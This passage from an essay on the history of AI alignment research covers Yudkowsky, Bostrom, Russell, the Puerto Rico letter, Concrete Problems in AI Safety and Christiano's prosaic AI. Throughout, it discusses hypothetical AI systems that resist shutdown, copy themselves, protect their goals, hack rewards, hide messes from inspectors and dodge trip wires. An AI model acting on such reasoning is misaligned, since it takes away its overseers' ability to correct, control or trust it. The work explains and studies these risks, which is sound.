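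A fire traps the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. If the user had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The Pump has a regret button that makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam kills the user before the user can press it, which also makes a reset unlikely.

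The request to rescue someone from a building sounds much safer than it is, because a human rescuer would never consider blowing the building up. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a popular retelling, makes the same point with the example of baking a cake. A human baker doesn't need to be told to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, but a mind without human common sense would need all of those instructions and more.

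Yudkowsky concluded that what people want has no short description, so a simple stated goal leaves out something important. This idea is known as *complexity of value*. The user wants the mother alive, unhurt and not terrified, and would let the family dog die to save her but would prefer that it lived. Yudkowsky thought a complete description of such judgements would be finite but very long. In 2024 he added that he had meant the length of what must go into the machine's goal, and had never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Critics nevertheless say language models weaken his larger argument.

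The story is convincing about goals someone writes down as a physical measurement, such as distance from a building. It is weaker evidence about goals a machine learns, because the Pump can't learn. Lists of goals also go wrong at a much smaller scale. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. A very cautious car also brakes so often that it makes its passengers sick.

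### What people would want if they knew more

Three years before the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky had proposed a way to avoid writing such lists. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) treated what people want as a sum, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, with roughly one part for each human drive. If programmers write ten moral principles that copy the first ten parts fairly well but imperfectly, the machine maximises those copies, V₁ + … + V₁₀, and ignores U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. It might, for example, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky admitted that human psychology does not run on utility functions, but thought that this made the mismatch worse.

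Yudkowsky wanted the machine to work out what people would want under better conditions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A does what Fred said without helping him. He used *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Finding it means predicting what Fred would choose if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the murder.

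*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, makes such predictions for all of humanity and acts where they agree. It considers how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. The machine also needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When the predictions become too uncertain or contradictory, the machine should wait, call a programmer or shut down.

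The programmers still have to choose the first method of prediction, and they may choose badly, so Yudkowsky meant it only as a starting point. The machine would use it to predict what method, or what code, humanity would prefer instead. If people turned out not to want a machine that acts on their extrapolated wishes, it would replace itself with something else or shut down. Yudkowsky thought that programmers had no more right than anyone else to decide the future. He also expected later generations to look back on some ordinary modern practice as people now look back on slavery, and a fixed list of principles would preserve that practice.

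But a method that is wrong about what people want will also be wrong about their views on its replacement. Yudkowsky accepted that the first method must already work well enough to answer extremely hard questions, and that building it might be impossible. Burden and colleagues point out that he didn't specify how much agreement counts as coherence. They read CEV as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, which seems right, because nobody could have started programming from it.

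Yudkowsky thought the hardest part was making sure that the goal inside the machine did what its programmers thought it did. He considered it less difficult to choose something good for the machine to do, and relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a well-specified goal stable while the machine rewrites itself. He complained that people preferred to argue about what the goal should be because that was more fun.

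People who said that specifying the goal was hard could mean either deciding what goal to give a machine or getting the machine to pursue it. Yudkowsky worried more about the second. His view of which problems were hard also changed. He had called reasoning about successor systems relatively straightforward, but ten years later it was one of the main open problems on MIRI's agenda.

### Bostrom's argument

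Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience. The book relies on two claims he had already published. The first, which Bostrom (2012) called the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not predict that anyone will build a bad one. But it undermines the hope that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also be clever enough to want what is good.

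The second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro had made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its goal includes none of this, but the robot cannot play chess if it is turned off, and extra computers would help it play better.

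The robot would protect its goal for the same reason. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes someone trying to make the robot value checkers too. The robot resists because it judges the change by its current goal, and the change would mean less chess. There are exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to change its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument about the off switch, while people at his lectures had stood up red in the face and screamed.

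The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people with such fears attribute an "alpha-male" psychology to machines, and said that being smart is not the same as wanting something. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) replied that Pinker was agreeing with the orthogonality thesis, and that nobody at MIRI expected machines to lust after power. If a superhuman machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, its best plan is to turn everything available into computers and remove anyone who might interfere.

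The chess robot may be a misleading example, though. In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, an online discussion of Russell's essay, one reader described a program that chooses each move only from the current position. However well it plays, it will never try to take over the world, because nothing beyond the board affects its choices. Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that compares plans for the future and can act outside the game. Another reader thought it suspicious that the one design simple enough to analyse should be dangerous and all the others safe. He noted that people often threaten each other, even though they don't have tidy utility functions either. The drives follow from a particular kind of design, so Bostrom's argument is only as strong as the case that people will want to build such machines.

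Bostrom also introduced the term *perverse instantiation* for achieving a stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. His best-known example is a superintelligence that makes as many paperclips as it can and converts the Earth into a factory. Limiting the number of paperclips may not prevent this kind of outcome. Burden and colleagues describe a system that has to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. Suppose it scores 1 if there are a million and 0 otherwise. If counting them once leaves it 99 per cent sure, its expected score is 0.99. If each further count removes 99 per cent of the remaining doubt, a second raises the expected score to 0.9999 and a third to 0.999999. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the system has a reason to turn the whole planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

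A programmer could fix this case by giving the system a small penalty each time it counts. But people would want to give a superintelligence harder and more important tasks than making paperclips, such as ending world hunger, and it could end hunger by killing the hungry.

Together these claims imply a deadline, because if a superintelligence will protect whatever goal it has, people must give it an acceptable one before it can resist them. MIRI reported a survey in which the median answer from leading AI scientists was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Bostrom and the writer of MIRI's post both expected it later than that. MIRI wanted more research immediately because it thought the problem would take several decades of preparation and only a handful of people were working on it. Its estimate of several decades was a guess, since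 nobody had finished a project like this one. On the survey's figures, researchers starting in 2014 had a one-in-ten chance of getting ten years or less.

### Russell's case against the fixed objective

Bostrom's examples all begin with someone giving a machine a goal, and Russell asked why anyone should give it a fixed one. AI researchers had followed economists and statisticians in treating the objective as something supplied from outside the system. They built systems that were better and better at maximising the objective, and when the result was bad they blamed the objective rather than the system. Russell found this a strange excuse, because people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it.

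In *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell called this approach, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it, the *standard model* of AI. He argued that the model itself is mistaken. A machine of this kind treats its objective as complete and correct, so choosing the objective more carefully does not remove the danger. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) found much of the book familiar, but picked out three chapters as worth discussing closely, including the one that explains Russell's own research programme.

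Russell had wanted this change in 2014. In the passage FHI reprinted, he compares value alignment to containment in nuclear fusion research, which physicists regard as part of their subject. He thought the field should aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and that regulating basic research was neither feasible nor the right response. One reader of the essay doubted that anyone could prove such alignment, since "human being" has no mathematical definition and people's values conflict. Another answered that a machine could still serve most people reasonably well unless those conflicts were drastic.

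Russell's proposed method was *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an early success, in which researchers built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown numbers. They worked out the numbers from a recording of a skilled pilot flying the helicopter, then let the computer fly it.

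A machine can do the same with probabilities. If U is a theory of what someone wants, then:

P(U | action) ∝ P(action | U) × P(U)

Suppose Russell's household robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner likes coffee. Someone who likes coffee would make it on 90 per cent of mornings, and anyone else on 10 per cent. After the robot sees its owner make coffee one morning, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

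The robot should help its owner get coffee without starting to want coffee for itself. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues expressed this as an *assistance game* between a person and a robot. The person's utility function scores both players, but only the person knows that function, so the robot has a reason to watch the person and ask questions. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a babysitting robot that normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed objective sets off anyway, while a robot in an assistance game treats her behaviour as evidence of what she wants and stays at home.

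Russell thought machines could learn human values in this way, partly because people have left an enormous record of what they do and how they feel about what others do. He also did not think that learning human values was intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He hoped that a cautious machine that began with a very broad range of theories would talk to people at length before it did anything serious.

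### Why the robot leaves the switch alone

The off switch is the clearest test of this idea, because a machine with a fixed objective usually does better if nobody can use the switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
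- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces the action and waits, an owner who never makes mistakes will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot leaves the switch alone because the owner has information that it lacks, so it needs no separate rule about obedience.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of acting at once, only if e is below 0.4. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better to ignore the switch.

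The robot's confidence matters just as much. If p is the probability it gives to the action being good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only if e, the owner's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the probability the robot gives to being wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will therefore act without waiting for an owner who makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time.

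### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The robot may be right to override its owner if its confidence is justified. MIRI worried about a robot that has learned all it can from people and is still wrong about what they want, a problem it called *fully updated deference*.

Astral Codex Ten explains the objection with a robot that has three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but a programmer reaches for the off switch, so it drops the first theory. Fully satisfying the robot's utility function, once it has learned everything, would score 1. Guessing between the two remaining theories scores 0.5 on average, as does making half of each. If the robot lets the programmer turn it off, people will pursue what they really want, which overlaps with the robot's utility function to some degree c. Shutting down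 therefore scores c, which is better than guessing if c is more than 0.5. With a million theories instead of two, a tiny overlap would be enough, which is the argument for expecting the robot to defer.

But the robot can also keep people away from the switch, study them until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory for a score of 1, making paperclips in the colour people like best. If resistance succeeds and takes little effort, it is the better choice whenever c is less than 1.

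Russell replied that the robot can end up certain about paperclips only if its designers gave every other theory a probability of zero, which they should never do. With a broader range of theories, it would stay cautious and ask permission. He also questioned whether a robot could refuse to be turned off and keep observing. If it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it would have a reason to ask about that too, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. He added that even if the robot settled on a utility function that was 0.1 per cent wrong, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

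Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't need to be certain to stop asking. It stops when it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits. Because it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself now. He also expected that any learning rule people knew how to write would settle very far from human values, rather than 0.1 per cent away.

Yudkowsky's side and Russell disagreed about whether having a machine infer values was progress. Yudkowsky's side said this only moves the problem, because someone must still write the rule for inferring values. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but a person can write a method for calculating it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values would almost certainly be much shorter than the values themselves,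 but denied that this would make a machine with the wrong rule any easier to turn off.

Astral Codex Ten concluded that Russell is right if the robot can't end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, and that Yudkowsky is right if it can. It probably can, even if it starts with a broad range of theories, because it also needs a rule connecting behaviour to wants, the P(action | U) in the formula, and that rule may be wrong. One reader of Russell's essay described an addict who calls his dealer knowing that he will feel worse the next day. A robot that assumes people always choose what they want will conclude that he wants the drug, and will grow more confident with every call. The off-switch result holds under its assumptions, but it protects people only while the robot believes it can still learn from them.

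### Work for professors

Researchers who took this view had two obvious problems to work on, which were inferring what people want from how they behave and keeping machines open to correction in case that inference went wrong. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value Alignment Problem* describes a project of this kind led by teams at FHI in Oxford and at Russell's centre in Berkeley. The Oxford team was trying to make reinforcement learners "interruptible", so that they don't resist being shut down. It also studied learners that incur a penalty when they observe their rewards, much as a household robot would have to take up its owner's time to ask a question.

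Russell wanted to change the aims of the whole field, so he also needed other AI researchers to join in. He said that even fairly unintelligent machines would need a good share of human values to work in people's homes or drive on public roads, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for the research. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reports on a public lecture Russell gave in Cambridge about containment, value alignment and common misconceptions about the risks.

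MIRI's supporters were delighted by Russell's essay. In the online discussion, one called it striking that an "entirely respectable and mainstream researcher" now held something close to MIRI's view, and said this had raised his confidence in the institute. Others pointed out that Russell's interest in the subject wasn't new. The 2009 edition of his textbook, the standard one in the field, already discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

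Another reader suggested that MIRI could win over industry by not mentioning the fate of humanity. For example, a company with a trading program that rewrites itself would pay for proof that the program will still try to make a profit after every change. But if the proof worked, the company would own a machine that keeps a fixed objective whatever happens, which is the kind of machine Russell wanted people to stop building.

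## The view that safety is a machine-learning problem that can be studied now

Other researchers thought the danger was real but believed they could study it in ordinary machine-learning systems, without first finishing a theory of agents or agreeing about superintelligence. Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, were already close to this position when they discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting.

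The transcript is 62 pages long, and MIRI published a short summary of the disagreements alongside it. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary. Yudkowsky felt that it expressed several of his views badly, so Steinhardt kept his own statements and added Yudkowsky's replies almost unchanged.

### What a thousand successful tests are worth

Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions about the world, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees under their stated conditions. If every trial is an independent draw from the same barrel, a thousand successes are good evidence about the next draw. A system with a 1% chance of failing each trial would pass a thousand in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. But a superintelligence acting in the world has options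 that it never had during the tests, so its behavior there is not another draw from the same barrel. Yudkowsky called this a *context change*.

He wanted to prove theorems about the machine's own reasoning, especially the part that rewrites the machine, rather than about the outside world, which he thought logic described badly. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. A risk small enough to accept once can therefore be too large to accept at every rewrite.

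Yudkowsky's example of a context change was an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way of producing smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei pointed out that the system would need a detailed model of what makes people happy to get them to smile, and he found it odd that anyone would combine such a model with so crude a goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI did understand the difference between happiness and a smile, but its programmers had misunderstood what it was doing because they had only a record of good behaviour.

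Steinhardt also argued that the world changes all the time, not only when a machine becomes superintelligent, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that many potentially catastrophic AIs might fail early in this way, so being safe and working at all would tend to go together. Yudkowsky thought that a safe AI has to work, but that an AI could work without being safe. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the rest of the system can notice, but no observation contradicts a bad goal.

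This distinction weakens Steinhardt's argument, which explains why a capable system would have accurate beliefs but not why it would have the right goal. He accepted that giving a machine a way to learn the right goal was a real problem, but he expected people to have plenty of incentive to solve it before AI became superhuman. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt knew of nobody. Yudkowsky said he expected that to still be true in thirty years.

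### Where to begin, and with whom

They were closer on whether safety has to be part of a system from the start. Steinhardt thought that designing for safety from the beginning would need the least technical work but the most persuasion, because the builders would have to agree to it. With more technical work, researchers could add safety later. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build with statistical learning within ten or twenty years, whose internal workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a system inside a Friendly AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system did not make decisions. He still objected to adding safety to a finished system.

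Amodei came to think the central disagreement was about transparency, meaning how easily people can see what a system is doing internally. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, easy transparency would be the reason. He didn't expect transparency to be easy, because he thought AI researchers look first for an algorithm that works, then try to understand it, and use it anyway if they can't. Steinhardt thought that finding a working algorithm and understanding it were more mixed than that, since programmers have to understand a system well enough to debug it. When Yudkowsky remarked during this exchange that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

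Karnofsky wanted MIRI to recruit academics in AI. He thought they lacked only the habit of choosing a problem because it matters. He also thought alignment was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and needed a whole field, as string theory does. Some of the hardest questions, in his view, should wait until better AI could help with them. Yudkowsky believed that academics lacked several other things. For example, he thought people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI did not attack their own ideas the way computer security experts learn to. Steinhardt answered that his adviser was always telling him off for the same fault, and Karnofsky replied that a field can supply the criticism its members don't supply for themselves. Yudkowsky also worried about a large public field because he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody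 had been able to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

Amodei advised describing the problems in plain English, explaining why they matter, and leaving the mathematics to academics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone outside would take it up, so he valued the obstacle from Löb's theorem. According to MIRI's transcript, he thought a real AI might never encounter the obstacle, but it was precise enough for other people to start on. This surprised Steinhardt, who had assumed that MIRI considered it a necessary step. MIRI's best-known mathematical problem was therefore partly a way of getting people to work on machines that reason about themselves.

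The two men then tried the plain-English method on the off switch. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that reads a digit every thousand instructions and stops if the digit is 1. Yudkowsky said this missed the point, because he wanted an agent that plans ahead and still doesn't block the button. Steinhardt needed several more attempts to understand which problem Yudkowsky meant, and then said it was too early to work on it because it depended on other problems. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a description in English isn't enough, although in 2016 Russell's group produced a mathematical version of the off-switch problem without MIRI partly solving it first.

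Three months later Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser more practical advice, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised and published. He would open with harm from badly engineered systems rather than with superintelligence, observe that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and conclude that someone has to work out how to prevent unacceptable software errors. He thought the problem very important even though he disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, which MIRI displayed prominently on its website. Researchers could therefore help without accepting MIRI's more unusual opinions, but they needed a way to measure progress, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

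Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked it because they feared it would attract work of almost no value. He had reason to share that fear from MIRI's workshops, where people who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could spend all day close to the subject without producing anything useful for Friendly AI. Most of the progress had come from those who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

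### A letter that almost anyone could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought MIRI's staff together with leading AI researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, but the organisers admitted no journalists, and participants agreed not to repeat anyone's statements without permission. Most sessions dealt with economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One session, on Sunday afternoon, was about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction and whether Friendly AI was possible. Bostrom and Elon Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Steinhardt, Christiano, Soares and Muehlhauser also attended.

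The open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and the closest it comes to a warning is a reference to avoiding "potential pitfalls". Press coverage used stronger language. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, for example, said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that doesn't appear in the letter.

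*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, listed more than 70 signatories on 11 January. By the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks, and all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom. The list shows that safety research had become respectable. The signatories didn't necessarily agree about the problem, though, because someone who cared only about self-driving cars could accept everything in the letter.

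A longer document with the same title set out what the research might be. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, began with short-term questions, such as which jobs machines would take over, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. For computer scientists they distinguished four tasks:

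- *Verification* is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- *Validity* is making sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't behave badly anyway.
- *Security* is preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
- *Control* is keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". It can fail to protect people if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell's textbook gives an example of a wrong ψ, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can tip out its container and clean up the same dirt again and again, so the requirement should have been a clean floor.

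The document turned to machines that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks only after several pages on employment, law and software engineering. Without making a prediction, it argued that the chance of success need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. MIRI's concerns appeared in this later part. The problem of how a system can trust its successors, for example, was listed as a topic in verification, with the comment that nobody yet knew whether it could be overcome.

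### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known statement of the machine-learning view, appeared the following year. Amodei and Steinhardt wrote it with Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Christiano, whose work on it was partly funded by one of the grants that followed the open letter. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning spread and as systems worked in more complicated surroundings with less supervision. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and suggested experiments for each.

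**Side effects.** Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 for every second it takes, and there is a vase in the way. Going through the vase takes 5 seconds and scores 5, while going around it takes 7 and scores 3, so the robot breaks the vase. Its designer could deduct points for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

A more general remedy is to deduct points for any change to the room. If the robot loses 3 points for each object it disturbs other than the box, the direct route scores 2 and the robot goes round. But if the rule penalizes every difference from how the room started, the robot also has a reason to stop people moving their own chairs. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. Standing still is also hard to define, because it may be dangerous for a robot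 holding a heavy box to stop suddenly.

To test such penalties, Amodei and colleagues proposed a simple simulated world in which the robot moves a block past many obstacles. The experimenter rearranges the obstacles on every attempt and checks whether the robot learns to avoid them without being told to.

**Reward hacking.** A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, because cleaning an office well takes a lot of it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also cited the evolved circuit that turned into a radio, which Soares had used to show the limits of testing. They took it as one of many signs that reward hacking has general causes and isn't just a series of careless mistakes by designers.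 One such cause is that a robot sees the office only through imperfect sensors, so its reward can rise while the office stays dirty.

Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment with a "delusion box", an object in a simulated world that lets a learning program distort its own observations. Earlier researchers had attached such boxes to simple environments. Amodei's group wanted worlds with realistic physics, where a program might, for example, alter the light reaching its camera. They wanted to find training methods that keep the program working on its task in the outside world instead of distorting what it observes.

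**Scalable oversight.** The best judge of the robot's work might be someone who spends several hours inspecting the office. Inspecting for three hours after each of 10,000 training attempts would take one person about fifteen years of full-time work. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or any dirt is visible, with an occasional full inspection to catch cases where those signals are wrong. Hiding a mess under the rug would then be a poor strategy, because it would please the user but fail the inspection.

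A first test could use a standard exercise in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The experimenter would reveal the reward on only a random 10 per cent of attempts and check whether the program still learns almost as fast. The next test would use Atari games and let the program choose when to request its score.

**Safe exploration** is the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, for example, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little knowledge of them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such hard-coded rules work only when a few things can go wrong and the engineers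 know all of them. The paper proposed testing systems in a set of simulated worlds with many different traps. The traps would have enough in common for a careful learner to predict them, but would vary enough that it could not pass by memorising one.

**Distributional shift** occurs when a system meets situations in use that differ from those in its training. A cleaning robot might bring harsh factory chemicals into an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 2 per cent of words wrong in clean recordings and 30 per cent in noisy ones. If 10 per cent of the training recordings are noisy, its average error in training is 4.8 per cent. If half the recordings in use are noisy, its average error rises to 16 per cent.

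The developers can predict the higher figure by weighting each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), which gives a noisy recording a weight of 5 and a clean one a weight of 5/9. This assumes that the correct transcription of a given recording is the same in both settings, which Amodei and colleagues called a very strong assumption that nobody can test.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that a system should at least be able to detect when it is performing badly. Speech recognisers of the time often assigned high confidence to wrong transcriptions of noisy or accented speech. The paper proposed training one on a standard set of recordings so that its confidence stayed accurate on unfamiliar ones, even if the transcriptions were poor.

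### Whether small failures prepare anyone for large ones

Amodei and colleagues did not rule out larger accidents, but they thought the risk was hard to judge and that arguing about superintelligence led to imprecise speculation. Their best argument is that small and large failures can have the same cause. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess and a superintelligence that seizes its reward button both raise their score without doing the work. If a remedy fails on the robot, there is no reason to trust it on the superintelligence, so small experiments can rule out bad ideas even though they can't prove that a remedy will always work. By contrast, in MIRI's work on computers with unlimited processing power, researchers could find out that an idea was wrong only by finding a flaw in the mathematics.

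The experiments also did not require a new institution. A graduate student could run the pole-balancing experiment or train the speech recogniser without having an opinion on when superintelligence would arrive. As Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser, researchers who can see the next difficulty should work on it whether advanced AI is twenty or a hundred years away.

But the features that made these problems easy to start working on also made it likely that someone would work on them even without a concern for safety. Amodei and colleagues noted that learning from scarce rewards would help reinforcement learning whether or not it improved safety, that a speech recogniser that can detect when it is likely to be wrong is obviously useful, and that safe exploration had already been studied extensively. MIRI had deliberately left such problems out of its 2014 agenda. Muehlhauser's experience with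 the workshops also applies to machine learning, since a student can improve the score on the pole exercise without learning anything about supervising a system whose behaviour people can't easily judge.

MIRI's main objection was the context change. Muehlhauser argued to Steinhardt that engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but can't do this with an AI that is improving itself and is already more capable than they are. In the formula for distributional shift, p₀(x) is zero for a situation that never occurred in training, so no weighting of the training examples can provide evidence about it. The AI that could not yet manufacture smiling faces had passed every test, but none of those tests had given it the option of manufacturing them.

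In reply, Steinhardt proposed working along a scale, from existing systems to the slightly harder ones that would follow. He admitted that the easy end might need an entirely different kind of work from the hard end. Muehlhauser thought this would be common, though he agreed that insights could still carry over. Amodei and colleagues had in effect made the context change one of their five problems. A system that recognises unfamiliar situations could stop and ask for help. This works well when the danger comes from a mistaken belief, but it helps less in the smiling-faces case, where the machine is not mistaken about its situation and has no reason to ask.

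"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also described how a test could mislead developers. They can deliberately leave a weakness in a system's reward as a trip wire, and shut the system down if it exploits the weakness. But a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and go on doing harm that is harder to see.

The strength of the objection depends largely on how suddenly systems' abilities exceed what their tests covered. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its developers have recent evidence from a very similar system, and they can expect minor accidents before major ones. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2013, saying he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters were going to grow gradually enough to plot on a chart, but he didn't expect them to.

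## The view that the training methods already in use must be aligned

Paul Christiano thought that someone might build the first very powerful AI without any new ideas about how intelligence works, by running the learning methods of the 2010s with far more data and computing power. In a blog post of 19 November 2016, he called such a system *prosaic* AI and put the chance of it being built at more than one in ten. He argued that aligning it should be the largest focus of alignment research.

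His example of the danger was a company run for profit by a reinforcement learner, without human managers. It would make cheaper goods, but it might also profit from influencing governments and extorting other firms. The shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its computers and its reward. Nobody knew how to train the system to pursue what the shareholders wanted instead of an easily calculated number. People could agree to use only deliberately weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage over those who kept it.

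Christiano started with this case mainly because researchers could already describe it. In 2016 a programmer could write down a learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment. Alignment researchers therefore had something definite to align, and they would learn little of use by waiting. If the likeliest of several possible designs had a 50% chance of being used in the final system, a researcher working on that design could at most double their rate of progress by knowing the right one in advance.

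He may have overestimated how easy it would be to find definite tasks. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) still calls finding them a central challenge, because the research will matter most after AI has radically changed the world.

Christiano had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its approach is easy to confuse with his because both use ordinary machine learning, but Christiano wanted methods that would keep working as the system improved. A remedy for accidents in an existing system may work only because that system is weak. If an owner's inspections catch every mess a cleaning robot hides, the robot learns to clean, but a cleverer robot might learn to hide the mess where the owner never looks. Taylor and colleagues set the same requirement in MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda, in a passage that cites Christiano. They rejected,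 as a long-term solution, anything that depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

### An assistant that buys the wrong fruit

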